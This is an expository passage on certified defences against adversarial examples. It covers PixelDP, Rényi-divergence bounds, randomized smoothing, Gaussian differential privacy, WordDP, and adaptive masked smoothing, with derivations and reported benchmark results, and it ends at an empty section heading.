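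The correction splits the output into a positive part A₊(x) = max(0, A(x)) and a negative part A₋(x) = −min(0, A(x)). Neither part is ever below zero, so the bound applies to each, and A(x) = A₊(x) − A₋(x). For outputs between a and b, with a ≤ 0 ≤ b, the upper limit is

E[A(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A₊(x)] − e^(−ε) · E[A₋(x)] + bδ − e^(−ε)aδ.

The first term lets the positive part grow as much as possible, while the second lets the negative part shrink as much as possible. The δ terms are both positive or zero, since a is not above zero. The lower limit reverses the roles:

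E[A(x′)] ≥ e^(−ε) · E[A₊(x)] − e^ε · E[A₋(x)] − e^(−ε)bδ + aδ.

For the function that always returns −0.5, the limits are now −0.82 and −0.30, and the true value lies between them.

The error did not affect the classification results, because classification scores lie between 0 and 1. The corrected version matters for regression, where a network predicts a number such as a change in temperature. The defender must then estimate the averages of the prediction's positive and negative parts separately. If the prediction has no natural limits, the defender can cut it off at some large value or use noise with δ = 0, such as Laplace noise.

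## PixelDP: building the defence and measuring it

A PixelDP network is an ordinary image classifier with one extra layer, which adds random noise. The layers before the noise, g, turn the image x into a list of numbers. The layers after it, h, turn the noisy list into class scores. One run of the network computes

A(x) = h(g(x) + Z),

where Z is a list of independent random values that average zero. An image passes through the system in six steps:

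1. The early layers compute g(x). Lecuyer and colleagues keep these layers simple enough to calculate their sensitivity Δ, the most that g(x) can change per unit of change in the image.
2. The noise layer adds a random value to each number in g(x).
3. The remaining layers process the noisy numbers and end with a softmax score for each class.
4. The network repeats the run with fresh noise, often hundreds of times, and averages each class's scores.
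5. A statistical bound turns each average into a range that very probably contains the true expected score.
6. The network returns the class with the highest average and the largest perturbation size for which these ranges satisfy the robustness condition.

### How much noise to add

The defender builds the network for perturbations up to a chosen size L. To satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy at that size, the noise needs a standard deviation of

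- σ = √2 · Δ₁ · L / ε for Laplace noise, which gives δ = 0;
- σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂ · L / ε for Gaussian noise, with ε up to 1.

These are the database formulas multiplied by L, so protection against a perturbation twice as large takes twice as much noise. Both sensitivities use the attacker's norm to measure the change in the image. To measure the resulting change in g(x), Δ₁ uses the L1 norm and Δ₂ uses the L2 norm.

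In their main experiments, Lecuyer and colleagues used Gaussian noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 and kept Δ₂ at or below 1. This gives a standard deviation of about 2.5L, or 0.25 for L = 0.1 and 0.76 for L = 0.3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### Four places for the noise

The simplest place to add the noise is the image itself. g is then the identity function, so its sensitivity is 1 for L1 perturbations with Laplace noise and for L2 perturbations with Gaussian noise.

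Another option is to add the noise after the first layer. This layer is usually linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the layer's sensitivity can be computed from the weights. Suppose a layer turns two inputs into the outputs 0.6x₁ and 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 changes the outputs by 0.6 and 0.8, which is an L1 size of 1.4 and an L2 size of 1. Raising x₂ by 1 changes them by 0.5 in total. For L1 perturbations, Δ₁ = 1.4 and Δ₂ = 1. For L2 perturbations, Δ₂ is the largest singular value of the table of weights, which is 1.08 here. Exact values for L-infinity perturbations are hard to compute, so Lecuyer and colleagues use loose upper bounds, which require much more noise.

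The defender can also add the noise deeper in the network and bound the sensitivity at that point by multiplying the sensitivities of the earlier layers. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a sensitivity of 1, so it leaves the bound unchanged. But the bound becomes looser with every layer, because the change that most affects one layer need not produce the change that most affects the next. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales a layer's values, does not seem to allow such a bound. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early.

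The last option is to put the noise in a separate network. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and engineers often use one to remove noise from images. Lecuyer and colleagues train an autoencoder with a noise layer inside it, place it in front of an existing classifier and then briefly retrain the classifier on its output. The autoencoder is much smaller than the classifier, so it trains much faster. They used this method to defend Inception-v3, which Google had already trained on ImageNet. The encoder had three convolutional layers, with the noise after the first, and they retrained Inception for 20,000 steps while keeping the autoencoder fixed.

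In 2020, *Denoised Smoothing* used a similar arrangement, with a specially trained denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. It applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

Adding noise early in the network is enough because the later layers only process the noisy numbers, and this post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee through to the final scores. Inception-v3 has 48 layers and 23 million parameters, and the proof doesn't require analysing them. The only condition is that no connection carries information from before the noise to the layers after it. Skip connections are common in modern networks, and one that bypassed the noise would give the later layers information about the image without noise.

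Earlier defences had also added randomness to networks. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, some failed because the noise was too weak for the sensitivity of the layers before it, while another added noise at every layer when noise at one layer would have been enough.

### Keeping the sensitivity fixed during training

A certificate depends only on the noise added at prediction time, so in theory the defender could train the network without noise. When Lecuyer and colleagues tried this, certified accuracy was close to zero. The network needs training on noisy inputs to give the correct class a high score.

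Training with noise causes a different problem if a trained layer comes before the noise. Noise makes images harder to classify, and training can reduce its effect by enlarging that layer's weights. If the weights grow by a factor of 100, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 becomes negligible relative to the layer's outputs. But Δ also grows by a factor of 100, so the same noise protects only against perturbations a hundredth of the size. Training cancelled the temperature in defensive distillation in a similar way, by enlarging the logits.

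Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by keeping the sensitivity of the early layers at or below 1. For L1 perturbations, they rescale the weights attached to each input value. In the example above, they would divide 0.6 and 0.8 by 1.4 to use Laplace noise. For L2 perturbations, they adjust the whole table of weights after every training step so that its largest singular value does not exceed 1. They train the layers after the noise as usual.

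One of their networks originally standardised each image before classifying it. They also removed this step, because it made the sensitivity depend on the image. The undefended network became slightly more accurate without it.

During training, each image passes through the network with a single draw of noise. Over many rounds, the network learns to give the correct class a high score throughout the region the noise is likely to reach. This widens the gap between the top two expected scores, as the robustness condition requires.

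### From averages to a certified size

The average of n runs is only an estimate of the expected score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of values between 0 and 1, limits the error. With K classes, all the estimates lie within

√(ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n))

of the true expected scores with probability at least η. The defender subtracts this error from the top class's average and adds it to the others before checking the robustness condition.

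To find the largest certified size, the defender keeps the noise at the level used for prediction and searches for the largest perturbation at which the condition still holds. A larger perturbation size raises ε, which makes the condition harder to meet. The certified size differs between images because their scores differ.

For example, suppose a ten-class network was built for L = 0.1, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, and gives an image an average score of 0.85 for "car" and 0.05 for "truck". The table shows the largest certified size for η = 0.95 if δ stays at 0.05.

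| Runs | Possible error | Lower limit for "car" | Upper limit for "truck" | Largest certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.045 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.089 |

With exact expected scores, the certified size would be 0.1, so estimating them from even 1,000 runs reduces it by a tenth. The defender can make the probability of a false certificate arbitrarily small by using more runs. An attacker can exploit the remaining probability only by submitting the same altered image many times, in the hope that one set of noise draws produces a false certificate, or by controlling the source of randomness.

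A defender can use certificates in two ways. If a person can handle some cases, the system might act only on predictions with a large enough certified size. If the system must classify everything, the defender can compute certificates for a test set. The certified accuracy at size T is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at T or more. It is a lower bound on the network's accuracy on that set under any attack up to size T.

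### Accuracy and certificates in 2018

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small colour images in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (1.4 million training images in 1,000 classes). They used Inception-v3 for ImageNet, a small three-layer network for MNIST and a 28-layer Wide ResNet for the other three. The table shows the share of unaltered test images that each network classified correctly when built for L2 perturbations of different sizes.

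| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| Built for L = 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | not given |
| Built for L = 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| Built for L = 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| Built for L = 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

At L = 0.1, the defence lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and by 16 on CIFAR-100, but barely changed it on MNIST. At L = 1.0, there was so much noise that even the MNIST network did little better than guessing.

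The ImageNet network built for L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at an L2 size of 0.09, and the one built for L = 0.3 had 40% at 0.2. In slides from a 2019 conference, Lecuyer and colleagues give figures for what appear to be the same two networks, labelled by their noise level instead of L.

| ImageNet network | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.05 | Certified at 0.1 | Certified at 0.2 |
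|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for L = 0.1 | 68% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Built for L = 0.3 | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

The fall from 59% at 0.09 to zero at 0.1 probably comes from the Gaussian noise formula, which holds only for ε up to 1. If δ stays at 0.05, a network built for L = 0.1 at ε = 1 cannot certify anything beyond 0.1, however high its top score is. A larger δ raises this limit, but only to about 0.14.

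More noise therefore allows larger certificates but lowers accuracy, so the best choice of L depends on the perturbation size that matters to the defender. On CIFAR-10, the network built for L = 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy for sizes up to 0.03. The network built for L = 0.1 was best from 0.03 to 0.14, and the one built for L = 0.3 did better above 0.14.

These sizes are small. An ImageNet image has about 268,000 colour values, so an attacker limited to an L2 size of 0.2 can change one value by 0.2, or all of them by about a tenth of a step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

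Lecuyer and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring classes on CIFAR-10. The original method averages the softmax probabilities across runs, while the alternative gives the top class in each run a score of 1 and every other class 0, then averages those scores. If "car" has a probability of 0.7 in every run, its average is 0.7 with the first method and 1 with the second. The second method gave higher certified accuracy because it widened the gap between the top class and the rest and had a tighter bound on the measurement error. However, the network did slightly worse against actual attacks.

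For L1 perturbations, Laplace noise did better than Gaussian noise at L = 0.1, with a certified accuracy of 73% compared with 65.4% at a perturbation size of 0.19. At L = 0.3, Gaussian noise was ahead by about 1.5 percentage points throughout.

### Attacks adapted to the noise

A certificate gives only a lower bound on accuracy, so Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked the networks to measure their accuracy in practice. They used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack on 1,000 random test images from each data set. To account for the random noise, they averaged the gradient over 20 draws at every step, as Athalye and colleagues had advised.

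They also built a version of projected gradient descent that averaged 15 draws per step and started from 15 slightly different points. In the L2 version, they rescaled each gradient to a fixed length to keep the attack moving where the scores were nearly flat. The attack was a few percentage points less effective than Carlini and Wagner's but led to the same conclusions.

Three checks for gradient masking gave no sign of it. Accuracy fell to zero as the permitted perturbation grew, the attack did much better than random sampling, and multi-step attacks beat single-step ones. Masking could have made the accuracy under attack look too high, but it could not have invalidated the certificates, because their proof doesn't depend on any attack.

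On ImageNet, an attack of L2 size 0.5 reduced the accuracy of undefended Inception to 11%, while the PixelDP network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At a size of 1.5, the undefended network classified no images correctly, while the network built for L = 0.1 classified 30% correctly and the one built for L = 0.3 more than 39%. All of these attacks were much larger than the networks could certify against, so a stronger attack might reduce these figures considerably. No attack of size up to 0.09 could reduce accuracy below the certified 59%, barring a small chance of error in the estimated scores.

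### Comparison with other defences

Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP with two of the best defences of the time. One was a CIFAR-10 network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had protected with adversarial training, the main empirical defence that nobody had yet broken. The other was Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's certified defence for L-infinity perturbations. It required so much computation that Lecuyer and colleagues compared it with PixelDP on SVHN, where its largest released model had only two convolutional layers and one small fully connected layer. The PixelDP networks in both comparisons were built for L2 perturbations of size 0.1.

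| Test | PixelDP | Other defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 87.0% | Madry: 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity attack of 0.01 | 69% | Madry: 77% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity attack of 0.06 | 0% | Madry: 22% |
| SVHN, no attack | 93.1% | Wong and Kolter: 79.6% |
| SVHN, L2 attack of 0.5 | above 55% | Wong and Kolter: below 20% |
| SVHN, L-infinity attack of 0.015 | 58.8% | Wong and Kolter: 57.1% |
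| SVHN, L-infinity attack of 0.03 | 22.8% | Wong and Kolter: 32.7% |

Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, PixelDP matched or slightly beat Madry's network up to an attack size of about 1.2. This test favoured PixelDP, because Madry's network had been trained against L-infinity attacks. Under L-infinity attacks, which favoured Madry's network, PixelDP did worse at every reported size.

The results on SVHN reflect the size of the networks as well as the quality of the defences. PixelDP could protect a much larger network, which started with higher accuracy. This was a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that PixelDP would have performed better with networks of equal size. Wong and Kolter's defence also gave much stronger L-infinity certificates.

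Lecuyer and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the CIFAR-10 images that PixelDP certified at a size of 0.05 or more, which were over 60% of the total. The network classified 93.9% of these correctly. Under L2 attacks of up to 1.1, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate on its certified predictions than Madry's network was overall. This would benefit a system that can skip uncertain cases. However, Madry's network had to classify every image, including the hard ones that PixelDP could skip. A fairer test would also have let Madry's network skip the images it was least confident about.

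### The cost of repeated runs

PixelDP adds almost no training time. A training step for the CIFAR-10 network took at most 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.65 seconds without the defence. Adversarial training is much slower because it attacks every image at every step, and Wong and Kolter's method solves an optimisation problem at each step. The short training time was one reason PixelDP could work on ImageNet.

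Prediction takes more computation. One run took 0.01 seconds, 100 took 0.13 and 1,000 took 1.23. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a proper certificate typically needed about 300 runs, or 0.42 seconds, which is 42 times as long as a single run. A label without a certificate needed only 25 runs and took about three times as long as one. The runs are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can do them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

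The number of runs depends heavily on the gap between the top two scores. The slides give a formula for the number that guarantees the right top class:

n ≥ (2 / gap²) · ln(2K / β),

where β is the permitted probability of error. With ten classes and β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 requires about 1,500 runs, while a gap of 0.8 requires only 24. Most images are presumably closer to the second case, which would explain why 25 runs were enough in practice.

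### From pixels to words

The argument for PixelDP works for any input as long as the defender can measure changes to it and find a suitable way to randomize it. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to text classifiers, such as those that judge whether a film review is positive. Its defence, WordDP, treats the sentence as the database and each word as a record. The attacker may replace up to L words with synonyms, for example "film" with "movie". WordDP uses PixelDP's robustness condition with δ = 0.

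Gaussian noise doesn't suit this setting, because adding 0.3 to a word has no meaning. WordDP replaces it with the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy for choosing one item from a list. The list contains every sentence that differs from the input X in at most L synonyms. The mechanism picks a sentence X′ from it with probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(X′) / (2Δᵤ)),

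where u is a score for each sentence and Δᵤ is the sensitivity of that score. The classifier then labels the chosen sentence, and WordDP averages its class probabilities over many choices.

The score is u(X′) = exp(−d), where d is the difference between the classifier's probabilities for X′ and for X. Sentences that hardly change the prediction are therefore more likely to be chosen. Wang and colleagues assume d lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between 0.37 and 1 and Δᵤ is 0.63. At ε = 1, the highest-scoring sentence is at most 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the lowest-scoring one, so the choice is close to uniform.

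The mechanism needs the classifier's output for every sentence on the list, and if 20 words each have three synonyms, there are about 10¹² sentences. Wang and colleagues avoid this by picking n sentences uniformly at random and averaging their class probabilities, with each sentence weighted by exp(ε · u(X′) / (2Δᵤ)). This takes only n + 1 runs of the classifier. The random choices no longer follow the private distribution, but, as with repeated runs in PixelDP, the guarantee concerns the expected scores, so the procedure that estimates them doesn't have to be private.

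The privacy proof seems to have a gap, because it bounds the change in the scores but not the change in the defender's list. For "good film" with L = 1, the list might contain "good film", "fine film" and "good movie". If the attacker submits "fine film" instead, the list contains "fine movie" but not "good movie". The probability of "good movie" then falls from a positive number to zero, which breaks the privacy inequality for every ε when δ = 0. The problem disappears if L is large enough to cover every replaceable word.

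Wang and colleagues tested WordDP on film reviews from IMDB and news articles from the AG News collection. They compared it with *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which also certifies a classifier by averaging over random synonym substitutions. A substitution attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended classifier to 17.2% on IMDB and 19.4% on AG News. WordDP reached 97.2% and 71.9%, compared with 72.7% and 64.7% for SAFER. WordDP took 6.25 seconds to certify a film review, while SAFER took 230 seconds.

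The figures for WordDP are the best it achieved at any setting, and they count only altered texts whose originals it had certified. This is why 97.2% can exceed the 88.4% of unaltered reviews that the undefended classifier got right. Two empirical defences scored higher than WordDP on AG News, with 82.3% and 90.9%, although their figures cover all the altered texts.

WordDP also certifies only against word substitutions. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text-CRS* that WordDP and SAFER offer no guarantee against an attacker who inserts, deletes or reorders words. They also say it is impractical to assume that all synonyms are equally likely, and blame this assumption for relatively low certified accuracy. Their method gives closer synonyms a higher probability and uses a different kind of noise for each of the other three operations. For insertions, it adds Gaussian noise to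 the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the classifier.

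## Tighter certificates and defences that adapt to the input

PixelDP's certified radii are valid but much smaller than they need to be. Suppose a network labels 99% of the noisy copies of an image "car" and 1% "truck", and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. PixelDP's formula certifies an L2 radius of 0.55σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019) proved a radius of 2.33σ from the same two percentages, without using differential privacy. They also proved that no method can certify a larger radius from these percentages alone. Other researchers later showed that a more detailed form of differential privacy gives the same radius, and they used it to certify defences that process an image more than once.

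### Two losses in PixelDP's proof

An attacker who moves an image by an L2 distance r also moves the centre of its noisy copies by r. The certificate depends on how much the Gaussian distributions around the two centres overlap, which depends only on r/σ. PixelDP's proof underestimates this overlap for two reasons.

One is that the classical formula for Gaussian noise asks for more noise than the privacy guarantee needs. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the values in Lecuyer and colleagues' main experiments, it sets σ to 2.54r. The exact δ for Gaussian noise is

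δ(ε) = Φ(r/(2σ) − εσ/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/(2σ) − εσ/r),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. With σ = 2.54r and ε = 1, this gives a δ of about 0.001 instead of 0.05. The classical formula also holds only for ε up to 1, so PixelDP cannot certify more than 0.57σ even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

The other reason is that PixelDP's robustness condition uses a single pair of ε and δ, so it allows for failures that Gaussian noise cannot produce. Keeping the condition but using the exact δ raises the radius in the example from 0.55σ to 1.32σ. The rest of the gap to 2.33σ comes from the condition itself.

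### A bound from Rényi divergence

Bai Li and colleagues made the first large improvement in 2018. They measured the difference between the two noise distributions by the Rényi divergence, which for distributions P and Q and a number α above 1 is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[(P(z)/Q(z))^α],

where the average E is over values z drawn from Q. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same, and grows as P puts more weight on values that are rare under Q. For two Gaussians with centres r apart, it equals αr²/(2σ²). Like a privacy guarantee, it survives post-processing, so the divergence between the two lists of class probabilities is at most αr²/(2σ²).

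The proof then asks how large the divergence must be if the top class has changed. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, give the answer in terms of the two highest probabilities, p₁ and p₂. The divergence is at least

c(α) = −log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), with M = ((p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)).

This is the size of the smallest change that makes the top two classes equally likely, and M is a kind of average of their probabilities. The label is therefore safe while αr²/(2σ²) is below c(α), which gives a radius of σ · √(2c(α)/α). The defender can try different values of α and keep the largest radius. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the best α is about 1.4. Then c(α) is 2.55 and the radius is 1.91σ, more than three times PixelDP's.

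Zheng and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the noise that any method of this type needs against L2 perturbations. Gaussian noise exceeds the bound only by a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, so there is little room for another type of noise to do better.

### The worst possible classifier

Cohen and colleagues return the label that the network gives most often to the noisy copies, rather than averaging class scores. Lecuyer and colleagues had also tried returning the most frequent label. Cohen's group called the method randomized smoothing instead of PixelDP because their proof does not involve differential privacy.

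Their proof assumes nothing about the network except how often it returns each label. For the image above, the defender knows that 99% of the noisy copies fall in the region labelled "car", but not where this region lies. The defender therefore looks for the worst case, which is the region that contains 99% of the noisy copies of the original image but as few as possible of the noisy copies of the altered one.

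The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, shows that this region consists of the points whose probability density falls by the largest factor when the image moves. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the densities depends only on a point's position along the direction of the perturbation. The worst "car" region is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

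To contain 99% of the copies, the half-space must extend 2.33σ beyond the original image in the direction of the attack. If the attacker moves the image by σ, the boundary is 1.33σ away, and 91% of the copies are still labelled "car". A move of 2σ leaves 63%, and a move of 2.33σ leaves half. In general, after an attack of size r, the top class's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and p_A is the top class's original probability.

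If there are more than two classes, the top one can lose before its probability falls to a half. In the worst case for the runner-up, with original probability p_B, its region is a half-space on the far side, and its probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two probabilities are equal when r reaches

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

so every perturbation smaller than R leaves the label unchanged. For p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.2, R is 0.68σ, at which point both classes have a probability of 0.44 in the worst case.

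The table compares the three bounds for several pairs of probabilities.

| Top class | Runner-up | PixelDP | Rényi divergence | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.21σ | 0.58σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.57σ | 2.58σ | 3.09σ |

PixelDP falls furthest behind when the network is most consistent, because its radius cannot exceed 0.57σ. The Rényi bound has no such ceiling.

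The half-spaces also show why p_A and p_B alone cannot certify a radius larger than R. For any perturbation longer than R, a classifier made of these two half-spaces has exactly the observed probabilities and changes its label, and those probabilities are not enough to rule out that the network is this classifier. For a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, R equals the distance to the boundary.

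Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the nearest adversarial example is usually farther away than the certified radius R. It can still be fairly close. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with projected gradient descent and fooled it on some images at 1.5 times the certified radius.

### Certificates on ImageNet in 2019

As in PixelDP, the defender must estimate the probabilities by running the network many times. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. They then ran 100,000 fresh copies and calculated a lower limit on p_A that held with at least 99.9% probability. For simplicity, they set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

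The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With 1,000 copies, the maximum is 2.46σ.

They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with Gaussian noise added to the images, and certified 500 of the validation images. The table shows the best noise level they found for each radius.

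| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

The best PixelDP network had certified 40% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.2. The two results come from different networks, so the new formula may not explain the whole improvement. But the larger radii did require it, because PixelDP's formula cannot certify a radius above 0.14 at σ = 0.25. That formula would have given the same network a certified accuracy of zero at a radius of 0.5.

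Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while predicting a label from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. The classifier declined to answer when the leading label was not clearly ahead. It did so for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

A defender can certify a larger radius by collecting more information about the network. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure how often the network is right under a second type of noise, such as Gaussian noise without its largest values. The worst-case half-space would mislabel some copies of the input with this milder noise, so a network that labels them all correctly cannot be that half-space. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the second measurement gave consistently larger certificates than Cohen's formula. The method also certifies a radius that grows with the square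 root of the number of features, but only if the network makes no errors on noise below a certain length.

### Every classifier is a hypothesis test

PixelDP's proof was loose because it compressed the privacy guarantee into one pair of numbers. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), by Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su, introduced a form of differential privacy that avoids this compression. Differential privacy could therefore still be useful, although after 2019 it seemed to have been a first step that a better proof had replaced.

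f-differential privacy, or f-DP, is defined by how well an observer who sees one output of a randomized computation can guess whether the input was x or its neighbour x′. Guessing x′ when the input was x is a false alarm, and guessing x when it was x′ is a miss. The observer can avoid false alarms by always guessing x, but then misses every x′. The trade-off function gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate α. A computation satisfies f-DP if this lowest miss rate is at least f(α) for every pair of neighbours and every α, so a higher f means more privacy.

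For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and inputs a distance r apart, the curve is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), with μ = r/σ.

A computation satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if its curve is never below G_μ. For example, if μ = 1, an observer who accepts a false alarm rate of 5% will miss x′ at least 74% of the time.

A single pair of ε and δ corresponds to a cruder curve. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, write it as

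f(α) = max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)).

This curve consists of straight lines and lies below the true curve almost everywhere. The table compares the two curves for Gaussian noise with μ = 1, using ε = 1 and its exact δ of 0.127.

| Rate of false alarms | Lowest rate of misses, true curve | Lowest rate of misses, single pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 85% |
| 5% | 74% | 74% |
| 30% | 32% | 21% |

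The single pair is accurate at 5%, close to where one of its lines touches the true curve, but underestimates the privacy elsewhere.

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, including PixelDP's first author, Mathias Lecuyer, rederived Cohen's radius from the full curve in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024). The proof treats the classifier as an observer who guesses that the image is the original if the network outputs "car" and that it is altered otherwise. The false alarm rate is then 1 − p_A. A miss occurs when the network outputs "car" for the altered image, which under f-DP has a probability of at least f(1 − p_A).

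For the runner-up, the observer guesses that the image is the altered one if the network outputs "truck". The rate of false alarms is p_B and the rate of misses is at least f(p_B), so "truck" has a probability of at most 1 − f(p_B) on the altered image. "Car" stays ahead if

f(1 − p_A) > 1 − f(p_B).

With the Gaussian curve for μ = r/σ, the left side becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the right side becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These are the worst-case probabilities that the half-spaces gave. The condition holds for every r below (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is Cohen's radius.

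Another way to keep all the information is to use every pair of ε and δ at once. For each ε, the smallest possible δ is the largest value that the hockey-stick divergence

∫ max(P(z) − e^ε · Q(z), 0) dz

takes over neighbouring inputs, where P and Q are the densities of the two outputs. The resulting function δ(ε) is the privacy profile. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) describes it as the dual of the trade-off function, meaning that each one determines the other.

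In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the most useful pair is ε = 2.71 and δ = 0.35, the exact values for an attack of size 2.33σ. With this pair, the privacy inequality limits the total probability of all labels other than "car" to e^2.71 × 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.50 after the attack, so "car" keeps at least half of the votes, as in Cohen's proof. PixelDP could not have used this pair, because the classical noise formula holds only up to ε = 1 and PixelDP's robustness condition limits the top score directly instead of through the other labels.

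The best (ε, δ) pair depends on the probabilities, so the defender needs the whole privacy profile. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a general condition that searches over ε separately for the top class and the runner-up. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* also uses hockey-stick divergences to obtain optimal certificates. When a system uses several types of noise, profiles are easier to combine numerically than f-DP curves, which makes them useful against attacks that involve the training data.

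### Taking a second look

The main benefit of returning to differential privacy is its composition rules, which cover computations that use the same input several times. A defence could use these rules to adapt to each image, for example by first finding the important part and then examining it more closely.

Adaptation is hard to certify because the attacker can influence it. If a defence chooses its noise level separately for each image, Cohen's formula guarantees that the label stays the same only if the noise level does, and the defence may choose a different level for the altered image. According to Lyu and colleagues, this invalidates the certificates of several earlier adaptive methods. One earlier method, by Peter Súkeník and colleagues, had a valid proof but could adapt only slightly and brought little improvement.

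Gaussian differential privacy closes the gap. If one step satisfies μ₁-GDP and the next satisfies μ₂-GDP, the two together satisfy √(μ₁² + μ₂²)-GDP, even if the second step depends on the result of the first. For steps with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, μ is r/σ₁ and r/σ₂. The combination therefore gives the same certificate as a single look with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Two looks with noise of 0.707 count the same towards the certificate as one look with noise of 0.5, because each of the two contributes 1/0.707² = 2 and the single look contributes 1/0.5² = 4. Averaging two independent copies with noise of 0.707 also gives one copy with noise of 0.5. The second look can therefore depend on the first without making the certificate any smaller.

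Lyu and colleagues used this result against L-infinity attacks, which can change every pixel by a small amount. Ordinary randomized smoothing handles these attacks poorly because changing each of d features by s gives an L2 size of s√d, so the defender has to divide the L2 radius by √d. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the L-infinity radius is 0.021 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 0.007 for a 96-by-96 one. Adding an irrelevant background to a photograph therefore shrinks the certified radius even if the network's probabilities stay the same.

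Their defence works in four steps:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the image.
2. Use a small network to turn this noisy image into a mask, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance.
3. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise.
4. Combine the two noisy images, giving more weight to the less noisy one at each pixel, and classify the result.

The defender repeats the whole procedure many times and takes the most frequent label, as in ordinary smoothing.

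The gain comes from the third step. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and sets the others to zero, an attacker who changes every pixel by s affects only that quarter. The L2 size of the change halves, from s√d to s√d/2, so the second look needs only half the noise. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.707, the noise in the second look falls to 0.354. Combining the two looks reduces the noise on the kept pixels to 0.316, compared with 0.5 for one ordinary look with the same guarantee. Because the image is clearer, the classifier predicts its top label more often and the certified radius grows.

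Masking pixels does not help against L2 attacks, because an attacker could apply a perturbation of the maximum allowed L2 norm to only the pixels that the mask keeps.

### Results with masks

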